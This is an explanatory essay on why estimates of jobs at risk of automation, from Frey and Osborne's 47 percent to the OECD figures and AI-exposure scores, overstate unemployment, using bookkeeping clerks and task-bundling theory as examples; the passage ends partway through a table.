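# Why the share of jobs at risk of automation overstates unemployment

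## What "jobs at risk" means and what it leaves out

The share of jobs at risk of automation is the percentage of a country's jobs that machines could take over, considering only the technology. The best-known estimate is 47 percent for the United States, from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Thirteen years later, in November 2026, the US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (Sellers, 2026).

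The two numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The 47 percent is a judgement about what machines could do, with no firm date attached. The 4.0 percent is an estimate of how many of the people working or looking for work in one particular month had no job. Before a machine that could do someone's work leaves that person unemployed, an employer has to buy it, get it running and decide to manage with fewer staff, and the worker who leaves has to fail to find another job.

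### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A bookkeeping clerk at a small building firm enters supplier invoices into the accounts, checks the firm's records against the bank statement, phones a supplier about a bill that looks wrong and explains to the owner why cash is short this month. Each of these is a task, a single unit of work. The clerk's job is the whole set of tasks that one person does for one employer. An occupation is a category that statisticians use to group similar jobs, in this case "bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks". About 1.53 million Americans held such jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' page *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*.

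Jobs within one occupation can differ a lot. *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US Labor Department's occupation database, O*NET OnLine, covers both accounts payable clerks and accounting technicians, and the official definition allows any mix of calculating, posting and verifying. One clerk may work alone on a ledger all day while another spends half the week talking to customers who have not paid.

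Automating a task means having a machine do it to the standard the employer needs. Automating an occupation is much harder, because machines then have to do every task that employers still want done, in all the jobs the category covers. Frey and Osborne assessed whole occupations and gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at what individual clerks do and found, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, that only 24 percent of American bookkeeping clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The other 76 percent would still have that work to do even if software posted every invoice correctly.

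The official projection for the same clerks is a 6 percent decline between 2025 and 2035, or 85,600 fewer jobs. That is far below 98 percent, but the gap may slightly overstate the sceptics' case. Frey and Osborne, discussing an earlier round of projections, pointed out that the Bureau assumes ordinary technical progress and leaves out breakthroughs.

A job can be lost even if some of its tasks cannot be automated. Suppose an office employs ten clerks and new software takes over 30 percent of each clerk's hours. No clerk's job has been fully automated, but seven people can now do the work of ten. If the amount of work stays the same, three jobs may be lost. Job losses can therefore exceed the share of jobs at risk, because that share leaves out jobs lost when machines take over part of everyone's work.

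### Potential, exposure, adoption, displacement, unemployment

Writers on automation often confuse five terms. Technical potential is the work that existing or expected machines could do, regardless of cost, law or public wishes. Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Adoption is firms' and workers' actual use of a technology. Displacement is the loss of work by people whose tasks a machine has taken over. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job.

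Most recent headline figures measure exposure. *How many jobs will AI eliminate?* (Candelon, Zuluaga Martínez and Cavin, 2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers decide which tasks a technology can automate, find the occupations that contain those tasks, and add up all the jobs in occupations above some threshold. The International Monetary Fund estimated that 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed, and the Pew Research Center put 19 percent of American workers in its most exposed group. These figures don't show whether exposed workers will gain or lose. A clerk who can now reconcile the accounts in half the time is exposed, and may end up with a better job or no job.

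Technical potential can rise without any change in exposure. If software that used to help a clerk match payments to invoices becomes able to match them alone, technical potential rises a great deal, but an exposure score that counts tasks AI could "do or speed up" stays the same because it already included that task.

Many jobs are also exposed to technology that firms have not adopted. Arntz and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of German firms about "Industrie 4.0", the government's programme for linking factories digitally. About 18 percent of the firms knew the concept, and 4 percent had started a project or were about to.

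Radiology is the standard example of a profession adopting AI without workers being displaced. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Matt Robinson recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate, told a conference ten years earlier that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and the country is short of radiologists. Robinson explains that reading a scan is a task, while radiology is a job. The case shows that a profession can use AI every day and still be hiring, but it does not prove that AI creates work for radiologists, because an ageing population accounts for part of the demand.

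Displacement need not lead to unemployment either. Agriculture employed over 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent (Osborne and Frey, 2018, *Automation and the future of work*). Machines took over most of the farm work done in 1900, and over the following century people found other work.

Unemployment changes for reasons unrelated to automation, and it can also fail to reflect displacement that has happened. In November 2026, employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because the labour force shrank by 178,000 people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports both kinds of figure each month in *The Employment Situation* (2026), but the job count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households.

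The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If a hundred people are working or looking for work and five of them have no job, the rate is 5 percent. If one of the five gives up looking, the rate falls to four out of 99, or about 4 percent, though nobody has found a job. A displaced clerk who retires early also drops out of the count. Slow population growth also holds the rate down. With net immigration near zero, the economist Dean Baker argues in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), an average gain of 47,000 jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. The 4.0 percent rate in November 2026 therefore rules out mass unemployment, but it is compatible with considerable hardship for some people. The average spell of unemployment had stretched to 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021.

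### Three reasons not to read jobs at risk as job losses

Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. They also gave three reasons not to equate any such share, including their own, with expected job losses. Economic, legal and societal hurdles slow firms' use of new technology. Workers can switch to other tasks when a machine takes over some of theirs. New technology also creates jobs.

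Several hurdles can keep a firm from automating a job that a machine could do. The firm compares the price of the machine with the cost of employing a worker, and for complex tasks nobody knows when the machine will become cheaper. It also needs people who can run the equipment. German firms seem to have adopted computer-controlled cutting machines on a large scale only after the machines entered the apprenticeship curriculum. Driverless cars raise the legal question of who pays after a crash, and many people would rather have a human nurse than a robot.

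Arntz and colleagues concede that some of these obstacles may go away in time, so slow adoption is the weakest of their reasons over the long run. It looks weaker still for generative AI, which has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But Candelon and colleagues distinguish between employees who use AI on their own initiative and firms that reorganise around it. Reorganising is harder and slower, and it is firms that create or cut jobs.

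Arntz and colleagues cite research on earlier waves of computerisation, which found that most of the adjustment took place within occupations, as people spent less time on routine tasks and more on work that went well with computers. The same may happen to bookkeeping clerks. Truity's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, or Auditing Clerk*, a career guide that draws on the Bureau's handbook, predicts that clerks will enter less data by hand and spend more time analysing clients' books and suggesting savings. But the new tasks are usually harder than the old ones. Arntz and colleagues expect workers with few qualifications to bear most of the burden, and a clerk hired for speed and accuracy will not necessarily make a good adviser.

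New jobs arise in three ways. People are needed to design, build and maintain the machines. Firms with lower costs can cut their prices, sell more and so need more staff. Workers who become more productive by using the machines may earn more and spend it, which supports employment elsewhere. Gregory and other economists estimated that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. That is strong evidence against the idea that labour-saving technology must reduce total employment. But the estimate covers a period when computers mostly took over routine tasks and left a wide range of other work to people, so it is not enough to tell us what happens when machines can do much of that other work too. The new jobs also don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones.

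### How an estimate became a forecast

Frey and Osborne were fairly careful about most of this. They wrote that occupations in their high-risk group were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and added, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They listed what they had left out, including future wages, the price of equipment, regulation, political resistance and the chance that automating some tasks would free people for others. They also considered only jobs that existed in 2010, not new ones.

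Much of this caution did not reach the public. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* describes the Oxford researchers as predicting that 47 percent of US jobs "could be lost", and mentions coverage in *The Washington Post* and *The Economist*. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be lost* traces most of the headlines about massive job losses to this single study. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) list countries, including Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Africa, for which other researchers used the same scores to predict job losses. Even critics made the timing sound more definite. Both Arntz and colleagues and Coelli and Borland summarise the claim as one about the next 10 to 20 years, without the word "unspecified".

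In 2018, Frey and Osborne objected that people had read an "employment apocalypse" into their work. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote. They are right that they never estimated how many jobs would go or how fast, but the wording of their 2013 paper partly encouraged readers to treat it as a forecast. They wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and they expected most workers in transport and logistics to be in the first wave. Coelli and Borland also noticed this stronger wording.

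Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. He may be wrong, but this is a forecast of unemployment with a quantity and a deadline, so anyone can check it against the monthly figures, which isn't possible with the 47 percent figure.

### The steps from technical potential to unemployment

For a machine's ability to end in someone's unemployment, all of the following have to happen:

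1. A machine can do a task (technical potential).
2. The employer can separate that task from the rest of the job, or machines can do the rest as well.
3. The machine costs less than a person and works reliably enough.
4. Laws, labour agreements and customers allow its use, and the employer goes ahead (adoption).
5. The employer then needs fewer people, even after staff have switched tasks and lower prices have brought in more business (displacement).
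6. The people who lose their work look for another job and do not find one (unemployment).

Frey and Osborne estimated step 1. They also estimated part of step 2, because they asked whether machines could do all the tasks of an occupation. The steps also affect one another. Arntz and colleagues point out that if many people reach step 6, wages should fall, which gives employers less reason to install the next machine at step 3. Some of the harm from automation would then be lower pay, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

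## How the share of jobs at risk is calculated

To estimate the share of jobs at risk, researchers extend a judgement about what machines can do to hundreds of occupations, then choose a cut-off above which a job counts as at risk. Frey and Osborne did both in 2013, and most later studies used at least part of their work. Arntz and colleagues report that researchers who applied the 2013 scores unchanged to other countries also got high figures, such as 35 percent for Finland and 59 percent for Germany. Studies based on what individual workers do have put the share much lower, at 9 percent in one case and 14 percent in another. The drop is due partly to real differences between people's jobs and partly to how the studies calculate the share.

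### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

Frey and Osborne began with the 2010 edition of O*NET, which described 903 occupations. They merged these to match the categories in the government's employment figures and dropped those with missing data, which left 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs, about 97 percent of US employment.

They worked with a group of machine-learning researchers, and drew on a workshop in Oxford, to label 70 of these occupations by hand as automatable (1) or not (0). They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. For each one, they read O*NET's description and asked whether computer-controlled equipment of the day could perform its tasks, "conditional on the availability of big data". They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought every task could be automated. By Coelli and Borland's count, 37 of the 70 got a 1.

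For the other 632 occupations they used a statistical model. They expected three kinds of work, which they called engineering bottlenecks, to remain hard for machines, and they chose nine O*NET ratings to measure how much of each kind an occupation involves.

| Engineering bottleneck | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped or awkward work spaces |
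| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Most of these ratings measure the level of skill an occupation needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges quickly a medium level and open-heart surgery a high level.

The model combines an occupation's nine ratings into a single number, f, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−f). The probability is 50 percent when f is 0, 88 percent when it is 2, and 98 percent when it is 4. In the simplest version, f is a weighted sum of the ratings. Frey and Osborne got better results from a Gaussian process, a more flexible method that gives similar values of f to occupations with similar ratings and doesn't assume that each extra point on a rating such as originality has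 the same effect.

They tested the model by fitting it to half of the labelled occupations and checking its predictions against the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a random occupation labelled 1 above a random one labelled 0. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The Gaussian process scored 0.89 and the weighted sum 0.83.

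The model's estimate could also override the experts' label. The experts labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model classified them as automatable because their tasks resembled those of occupations labelled automatable. Osborne and Frey later cited Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the model had been right. Eatsa shows that a restaurant can run without waiters, but it isn't evidence that most restaurants will.

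The last step was to sort the 702 occupations by probability of automation and add up the jobs. Occupations at 70 percent or more were classed as "high risk" and held 47 percent of US jobs. Another 19 percent of jobs fell between 30 and 70 percent, and 33 percent fell below that. Each job in a high-risk occupation counts in full, whether the occupation's probability is 71 or 99 percent.

Each score is an estimate of the probability that the experts at the workshop would have labelled the occupation automatable, as Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019) point out in *Digitalization and the Future of Work*. Bookkeeping clerks scored 98 percent because their nine ratings are very similar to those of occupations the experts labelled automatable. The score does not mean that machines can do 98 percent of a clerk's work, or that 98 percent of clerks will lose their jobs.

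### How much depends on the cut-off and the labels

The 70 percent cut-off has no technological basis. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at risk for a range of cut-offs, using both Frey and Osborne's scores and scores from a simple weighted-sum model they fitted to the same 70 labels.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's scores | Weighted-sum model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 64.2 percent of jobs | 57.5 percent |
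| 70 percent | 48.2 percent | 53.9 percent |
| 90 percent | 31.2 percent | 37.6 percent |
| 95 percent | 16.7 percent | 30.5 percent |

This count includes only employees, which may be why it gives 48.2 percent at the usual cut-off instead of 47. With a cut-off of 95 percent, the same research would put one in six American jobs at risk.

The 70 labels are a bigger worry, because errors in them carry through to everything else. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, stresses that the labels were conditional on big data being available. The experts labelled taxi drivers automatable on the assumption that somebody had already collected vast records of roads, weather and driver behaviour, without being asked whether anyone could collect such records. Coelli and Borland add that gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs, so the condition left out some of the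 work the experts were supposed to judge. They also found some labels hard to understand. Accountants and auditors were labelled automatable, although O*NET's description of the occupation includes giving advice, and many of the listed tasks involve interviewing staff or interpreting how an organisation is doing.

Frey and Osborne's accuracy test shows that the experts' labels follow a consistent pattern, because a model trained on half of them can predict the other half, but the labels could still be wrong. If the experts consistently overrated how easy it is to automate office work, the model would reproduce that error and still pass the test.

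In Frey and Osborne's results, high-risk occupations need more manual dexterity than low-risk ones, with average ratings of 36 and 22, even though dexterity is one of the bottlenecks that are supposed to protect jobs from automation. Coelli and Borland found much the same pattern with other statistical models and concluded that the cause probably lies in the labels. The scores mostly separate jobs that call for originality and social skill from jobs that don't. That may be why airline pilots scored only 18 percent and industrial truck operators 93 percent. Wolters finds this odd because aircraft operate in a much more orderly environment than trucks.

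### From occupations to individual workers

Arntz and colleagues started with Frey and Osborne's scores but wanted to allow for differences between people in the same occupation. They used the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks individual workers what they do at work. Their procedure had five steps.

1. They attached Frey and Osborne's scores to the American workers in the survey. The survey had only broad occupation codes, so each worker initially got every score that belonged to his or her broad group.
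2. They ran a regression, which estimates how the score tends to vary with workers' answers about their tasks and with facts such as their education, income, sex, industry and size of firm.
3. They compared each worker's predicted score with the candidate scores from step 1, gave more weight to the candidates closest to the prediction, and ran the regression again until the weights settled.
4. They treated the final prediction as the automatability of that worker's own job and counted the workers at 70 percent or above.
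5. They applied the same equation to survey answers from 20 other countries.

Predicted scores were lower in jobs that require more education, cooperation with colleagues or time spent influencing other people. They were higher in jobs that involve a lot of selling, exchanging information or working with the hands. Only 9 percent of American workers had a score of 70 percent or higher. The average share across the 21 countries was also 9 percent, and the shares ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Austria and Germany.

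A country can have a low share of jobs at risk for different reasons. Korean workers do fewer automatable tasks than Americans with the same education, and more of them have the education that leads to jobs with few such tasks. The share also tends to be lower in countries that have invested heavily in information technology, perhaps because firms there have already automated the easy tasks.

Besides the bookkeeping clerks, most of whom have group work or face-to-face contact in their jobs, the authors give the example of retail salespersons. These scored 92 percent, yet only 4 percent of them work without either. (The figures on contact come from a separate American survey with finer occupation codes and played no part in the regression.)

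The retail example is weaker than it looks. Nearly all shop assistants deal with customers face to face, but customers can pay at a machine or order online instead. In the same study's regression, selling raises a job's predicted risk. Osborne and Frey make the broader point that employers can reorganise work to suit machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in rich countries ended up using tractors, because farms rearranged the work around the machine. Frey and Osborne had already described how a warehouse-robot company got round the problem of navigation by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. A survey of workers' current tasks can't show which ones an employer could later drop or simplify.

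### The same average risk, two different shares

Part of the drop from 47 to 9 percent comes from how the scores are distributed. Imagine two economies with ten jobs each.

| Economy | Scores of the ten jobs | Average score | Jobs at 70 percent or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Five at 95, five at 15 | 55 | 5 of 10 |
| Bunched | One at 75, four at 60, five at 47 | 55 | 1 of 10 |

If the scores are true probabilities, about five and a half jobs out of ten are automatable in each economy, yet the reported share of jobs at risk would be 50 percent in one and 10 percent in the other.

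The real estimates differ in the same way. Frey and Osborne's scores cluster near 0 and 100, which Coelli and Borland think is largely caused by the type of model and the nearly even split between ones and zeros in the labels. When Arntz and colleagues scored individual workers' jobs instead of whole occupations, both clusters shifted towards the middle and most jobs fell below the cut-off.

They attribute the shift to the variety of tasks within occupations, but a regression would produce some of it anyway. Its predictions vary less than the scores, because no set of survey answers accounts for all the differences between scores. In an ordinary regression, the standard deviation of the predictions, a measure of their spread, equals the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of the share of variation the regression explains.

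In the spread-out economy the average is 55 and the standard deviation is 40. If workers' answers explain a quarter of the variation, the standard deviation of the predictions is 20. If the answers explain only a tenth, it is about 13. If the predictions also follow a bell curve, about 23 percent of workers would be above 70 in the first case and about 12 percent in the second, although half of the original jobs were above 70. The two shares differ only because the survey predicts the scores less well in the second case. Arntz and colleagues used a regression designed for percentages, so this calculation does not apply exactly, but their predictions would also tend to fall closer to the average when the answers explain less. A clerk with a predicted score of 55 may have a job that is partly protected by dealing with people, or her answers may be a poor guide to her occupation's score.

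### How much of the gap is real

A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), applied the same equation to the same survey in two ways to try to separate the two explanations. The equation put 38 percent of American workers at high risk when it used the tasks of the median worker in each occupation, and 9 percent when it used each worker's own tasks.

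The gap between 47 percent and 9 percent is 38 points. On this evidence, the change of data and method accounts for 9 of those points, about a quarter, and differences between workers in the same occupation account for the other 29.

The second step makes such a difference because workers in occupations that look automatable specialise in different hard tasks. In an office with three clerks, one might train new staff, another negotiate with suppliers and the third deal with angry customers. Only one clerk does each of these tasks, so the median clerk does none of them. On paper the median clerk only keeps records and is easy to replace, but each of the actual clerks also does one of the hard tasks.

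This is a good argument and probably explains a large part of the gap, but the comparison may exaggerate how much. O*NET's ratings are averages, so they would show that clerks do some training, negotiating and calming of customers. Frey and Osborne's original data therefore captured part of the variety that the median leaves out.

Coelli and Borland doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation explain the gap at all. They think the low figure comes mainly from the survey's broad occupation groups. There are only 39, so much of what looks like variation within an occupation may be differences between distinct occupations that share a code.

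Osborne and Frey object that the regression also used workers' personal characteristics, such as pay and education. It predicts a lower risk for accountants who earn more, and a lower risk from driverless cars for a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi than for a man who has driven one for decades. They are right that this makes no sense as a claim about technology. Arntz and colleagues' finding that workers with little education and low pay face the highest risk is also partly circular, because education and pay were among the inputs.

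### The OECD's 14 percent

Two OECD economists, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), help to sort out these objections in *Automation, skills use and training*. They covered 32 countries and went back to the 70 expert labels instead of using Frey and Osborne's 702 scores. They linked the labels to survey questions about the same kinds of bottleneck and left out sex and other personal characteristics. They also avoided the 39 broad groups by using the Canadian part of the survey, which has detailed occupation codes (Quintini 2019, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*).

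They estimated that 14 percent of jobs in these countries were highly automatable. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) puts this at more than 66 million workers. A further 32 percent of jobs had an estimated risk of automation between 50 and 70 percent. The estimated share of highly automatable jobs ranged from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia, and was 10 percent in the United States.

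That American figure is the better one to compare, since 9 and 14 percent are averages over different sets of countries. When Nedelkoska and Quintini removed the personal characteristics and used finer occupation codes, the US share rose by only one percentage point, so neither objection explains much of the gap with 47 percent.

Osborne and Frey also attribute the OECD study's low figure to its linear model, which predicts hidden labels less accurately than theirs. The table of cut-offs above is evidence against this. When Coelli and Borland fitted a weighted-sum model to Frey and Osborne's occupation data, the share of jobs above 70 percent risk rose to 53.9 percent. A simple model doesn't produce low figures by itself; they appear when researchers switch from occupation data to individual workers' survey answers.

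That method still mixes real variety with the statistical pull towards the middle, and so does the OECD study. Osborne and Frey point out that the median job in that study has a 48 percent probability of being automatable. Most of its jobs are in the middle of the scale, so a count of jobs above 70 percent leaves them out.

Arntz and colleagues describe a German study by Dengler and Matthes that is harder to dismiss because it used neither the Oxford labels nor a regression. Dengler and Matthes classified 8,000 tasks in a German occupational database by hand as automatable or not, then calculated the automatable share of tasks in each of about 4,000 occupations. They still found only 15 percent of German workers in the high-risk group, against 12 percent in the study by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn. Their classification is also a matter of judgement, but they made it separately from the Oxford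 one.

The 9 percent estimate is probably somewhat too low, though nobody has measured by how much, and a figure in the low teens is a better estimate for a typical rich country. It covers jobs in which machines could have done nearly everything with the technology and work organisation of the 2010s. Frey and Osborne used a looser standard, since they allowed for tasks to be simplified and assumed that the necessary data would be available.

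### Exposure to language models

The 2013 list of bottlenecks to automation is now out of date. Frey and Osborne noted that chat programs had so far failed to convince judges that they were human, and thought it unlikely that machines would automate highly creative occupations "in the next decades". They rated paralegals at high risk of automation and lawyers at low risk. About ten years later, GPT-4-class language models had reached passing marks on the bar exam and the US medical licensing exam, according to Gupta and Kumar's *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026).

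Researchers have responded by rating smaller units than occupations. *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, an OECD working paper, uses AI experts' ratings of about 100 skills and abilities and links them to the occupations that need them. Others rate single tasks. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and other researchers, most of them at OpenAI, had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks in O*NET. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality.

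By that test, 80 percent of American workers have jobs in which at least 10 percent of the tasks are exposed, and about 19 percent have jobs in which at least half are. As with Frey and Osborne, the headline figure depends on the choice of cut-off.

These measures reverse the earlier ranking of occupations. Frey and Osborne found that well-paid, highly educated workers were least at risk. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) compared exposure measures from several studies and found that high-wage jobs were consistently more exposed. In rich countries, 5.5 percent of jobs are highly exposed, compared with 0.4 percent in poor countries. Within rich countries, the share is 8.5 percent for women and 3.9 percent for men.

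All of these ratings measure what is feasible, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list the neglect of adoption as a gap in the research.

Records of what people do with AI can fill part of that gap. Anthropic's Economic Index, published since February 2025, sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by the O*NET task they most resemble. In the first edition, users handed over the task in 43 percent of conversations and worked on it with the model in the other 57 percent. Unlike an expert's rating, this is evidence of use. But it covers one company's customers, and nobody can tell from a conversation whether the user was at work, whether the answer was good, or whether an employer changed its staffing as a result.

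### Scores for AI agents

AI agents are systems that receive a goal, choose their own tools and deliver finished work without a person stepping in along the way. Gupta and Kumar argue that older measures understate what agents can do, because they assume that a machine does one task and then hands control back to a person. Their own score adds up four numbers multiplied together for each task in an occupation:

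score = sum over tasks of (importance × capability × coverage × adoption)

Importance is the task's weight in the occupation, and the weights add up to 1. Capability is how well AI performs the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage is how much of the task an agent can finish without handing it to a person. It falls when the task's description contains certain words, such as by 25 percent for "negotiate" and 40 percent for "on-site". Adoption is an assumed S-shaped curve for how quickly firms in a region take up agents.

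Suppose a sales job consists of two equally important tasks, keeping customer records (coverage 1) and negotiating prices (coverage 0.75), and AI has a capability of 0.5 on both. For the San Francisco area in 2030, the assumed curve gives an adoption of about 0.91, so the job scores 0.40. Gupta and Kumar call anything from 0.35 to 0.65 moderate risk. For New York in the same year, the curve gives about 0.69, so the same job scores 0.30 and is low risk. The category changes only because the assumed adoption is different.

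Gupta and Kumar report that 93.2 percent of the occupations they studied will score above 0.35 in the San Francisco area by 2030. They studied 236 occupations in office, sales, legal, financial and health work, so this figure is not comparable with 47 percent of all jobs. The occupations they single out as most exposed, including credit analysts and judges, reach 0.43 to 0.47, well below the 0.65 that counts as high risk. They describe their parameters as calibrated, meaning they chose values to fit outside surveys and did not estimate them from what happened to workers. They also concede that searching for keywords misses a lot of human contact. For example, "consult with clients" doesn't trigger the deduction for dealing with people.

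These studies try to add adoption to the score. The drawback is that a reader can no longer tell how much of the score reflects the technology and how much is a guess about whether firms will adopt it.

### Why a high score can mean help or replacement

An exposure score doesn't show whether workers will gain or lose. One reason, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, is that wages depend on which tasks the technology takes over, and a count of exposed tasks doesn't show that.

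Two bookkeeping clerks who each have half of their tasks exposed get the same exposure score, even if automation changes their jobs in opposite ways. Suppose software enters the invoices for the first clerk, while she still handles disputed bills and talks with the owner. Her job now takes more expertise, so fewer people can do it and her pay may rise. The second clerk's software works out how to treat the difficult cases, and he only scans the paperwork and presses "approve". Many more people could now do his job, so his pay may fall.

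Highly capable agents could make the difference between the clerks irrelevant. Gupta and Kumar imagine an agent that closes a firm's monthly books at 80 percent of a bookkeeper's quality, with one person checking the work of fifty such agents. They argue that such a firm would have no reason to keep its bookkeepers for the remaining 20 percent of the tasks. Their argument depends on the firm being able to separate those tasks from the rest of the job and give them to a few reviewers without losing much.

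## Why a job can survive when many of its tasks are automated

Gupta and Kumar's imagined firm would first have to split up its bookkeepers' jobs, which has its own cost. Few jobs consist of one kind of work. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 types and used a language model to estimate how people in each occupation divide their time among them. By their estimate, one type of task fills more than half the working time in only 2 percent of occupations.

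A task bundle is a set of tasks that one person does because separating them would cost something. If that cost is high, an employer may keep a person doing all of the tasks even after a machine can do some of them better.

### What holds a bundle together

Handing work over takes time because the next worker has to learn what the last one knew. A bookkeeper who has posted a supplier's invoices all year can see at once why the March bill looks wrong, while a colleague who receives only the disputed bill has to read through the file first. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) weighs this lost time against the wages a firm can save by dividing work. In his model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so a firm that has a senior accountant type in invoices pays a senior accountant's wage for typing. Firms divide the work until the wages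 saved no longer make up for the time lost in handing it over.

Hand-offs between AI and people are more disruptive when nobody can predict the next task. A customer may call about a small bug and turn out to have problems throughout the account. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes a customer service firm in Hangzhou that has used its own AI model for two years and still needs human agents, partly to notice what customers don't say outright. A senior manager there said that giving the routine tasks to AI would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes". That is one manager's view, and a better model would presumably need fewer switches.

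Doing one task can also teach a worker what another requires. Garicano's example is a radiologist who reads a scan better after talking to the patient and looking through the clinical record. Similarly, a bookkeeper who enters the invoices herself may notice that a supplier has started billing twice. Serôdio adds in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that skill builds up inside a job over time, and that an employer loses some of it by giving the tasks to different workers or machines.

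The last reason is that someone has to answer for the result. When several people or machines contribute to one product, it is hard to tell whose mistake spoiled it. If software drafts a company's accounts and an accountant signs them, the bank will want to know whom to blame for errors, and an accountant who will be blamed will want a say in how the draft is prepared. This reason rests partly on law and custom, so governments could weaken it, but hand-off costs and learning would remain.

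### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. An employer can use the AI to help a worker with that task, so that she still does both and delivers the whole service, or have the AI do the task alone, which leaves a person with only the other one. The choice depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks.

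Suppose a clerk spends ten minutes on each supplier's account, six matching payments to invoices and four sorting out discrepancies with the supplier. With software helping her, the matching takes two minutes and the whole account takes six. If the software does the matching alone, she spends four minutes on discrepancies, plus however long she needs to find out what the software did. If that takes one minute, the total is five and the firm gains by separating the tasks. If it takes five minutes, the total is nine and the firm does better to have her do both tasks with the software's help, even though the software is equally good at matching payments in both cases.

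A job is a weak bundle of tasks if separating them costs little, and a strong bundle if separating them is expensive. In a weak bundle, AI takes over one task, the job narrows to the remaining tasks, and workers get a smaller share of the revenue. Employment in these jobs falls only if demand is inelastic enough, meaning that lower prices bring in few extra customers. Otherwise, as Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* explains, cheaper output can sell well enough to keep these workers busy. In a strong bundle, AI makes the worker better at her job, and she keeps the larger share of what customers pay because she still sells the full service.

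When a job's tasks are hard to separate, the job still needs a person, but the firm may need fewer people. If a clerk finishes an account in six minutes instead of ten, the same number of accounts takes 40 percent fewer clerks.

Garicano uses the model to explain why accountants and bookkeeping clerks have different prospects. Frey and Osborne gave accountants a 94 percent probability of automation, almost as high as that of the clerks. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5 percent by 2034 while the number of clerks shrinks. In Garicano's view, a firm can easily separate recording transactions from other work, but an accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal risk. This is a reasonable explanation of the forecasts, but they can't confirm it.

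Travel agents are a better test, because the outcome is already known. Searching for flights and issuing tickets proved easy to separate from giving advice. The occupation survived, but its employment is now more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. Those who stayed moved upmarket, charging planning fees and putting together personalised trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

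The example also shows a weakness in the theory. The travel agent's bundle of tasks looks weak in hindsight, but in 1995 the job of an agent who knew her customers' tastes and booked their holidays might have seemed hard to split up. Garicano said in a July 2026 talk that there is little good research on which bundles will survive (Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026). The theory will explain old cases better than it predicts new ones until economists can measure the cost of separating tasks before a technology arrives.

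### When the output needs every task

Dario Amodei, who has warned of very high unemployment, was more hopeful in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that would be true and when the job would need fewer people instead.

Whether a job survives depends partly on whether its tasks are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are done well. In the extreme case, the output is worthless if any task is missing. Suppose a firm employs ten bookkeepers, each working 40 hours a week. A set of client accounts requires ten one-hour tasks, the last of which is going through the results with the client. The firm completes 40 sets a week and charges $500 for each. Then software takes over the first nine tasks at almost no cost.

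| What the firm does | Hours per set | Sets a week | Bookkeepers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
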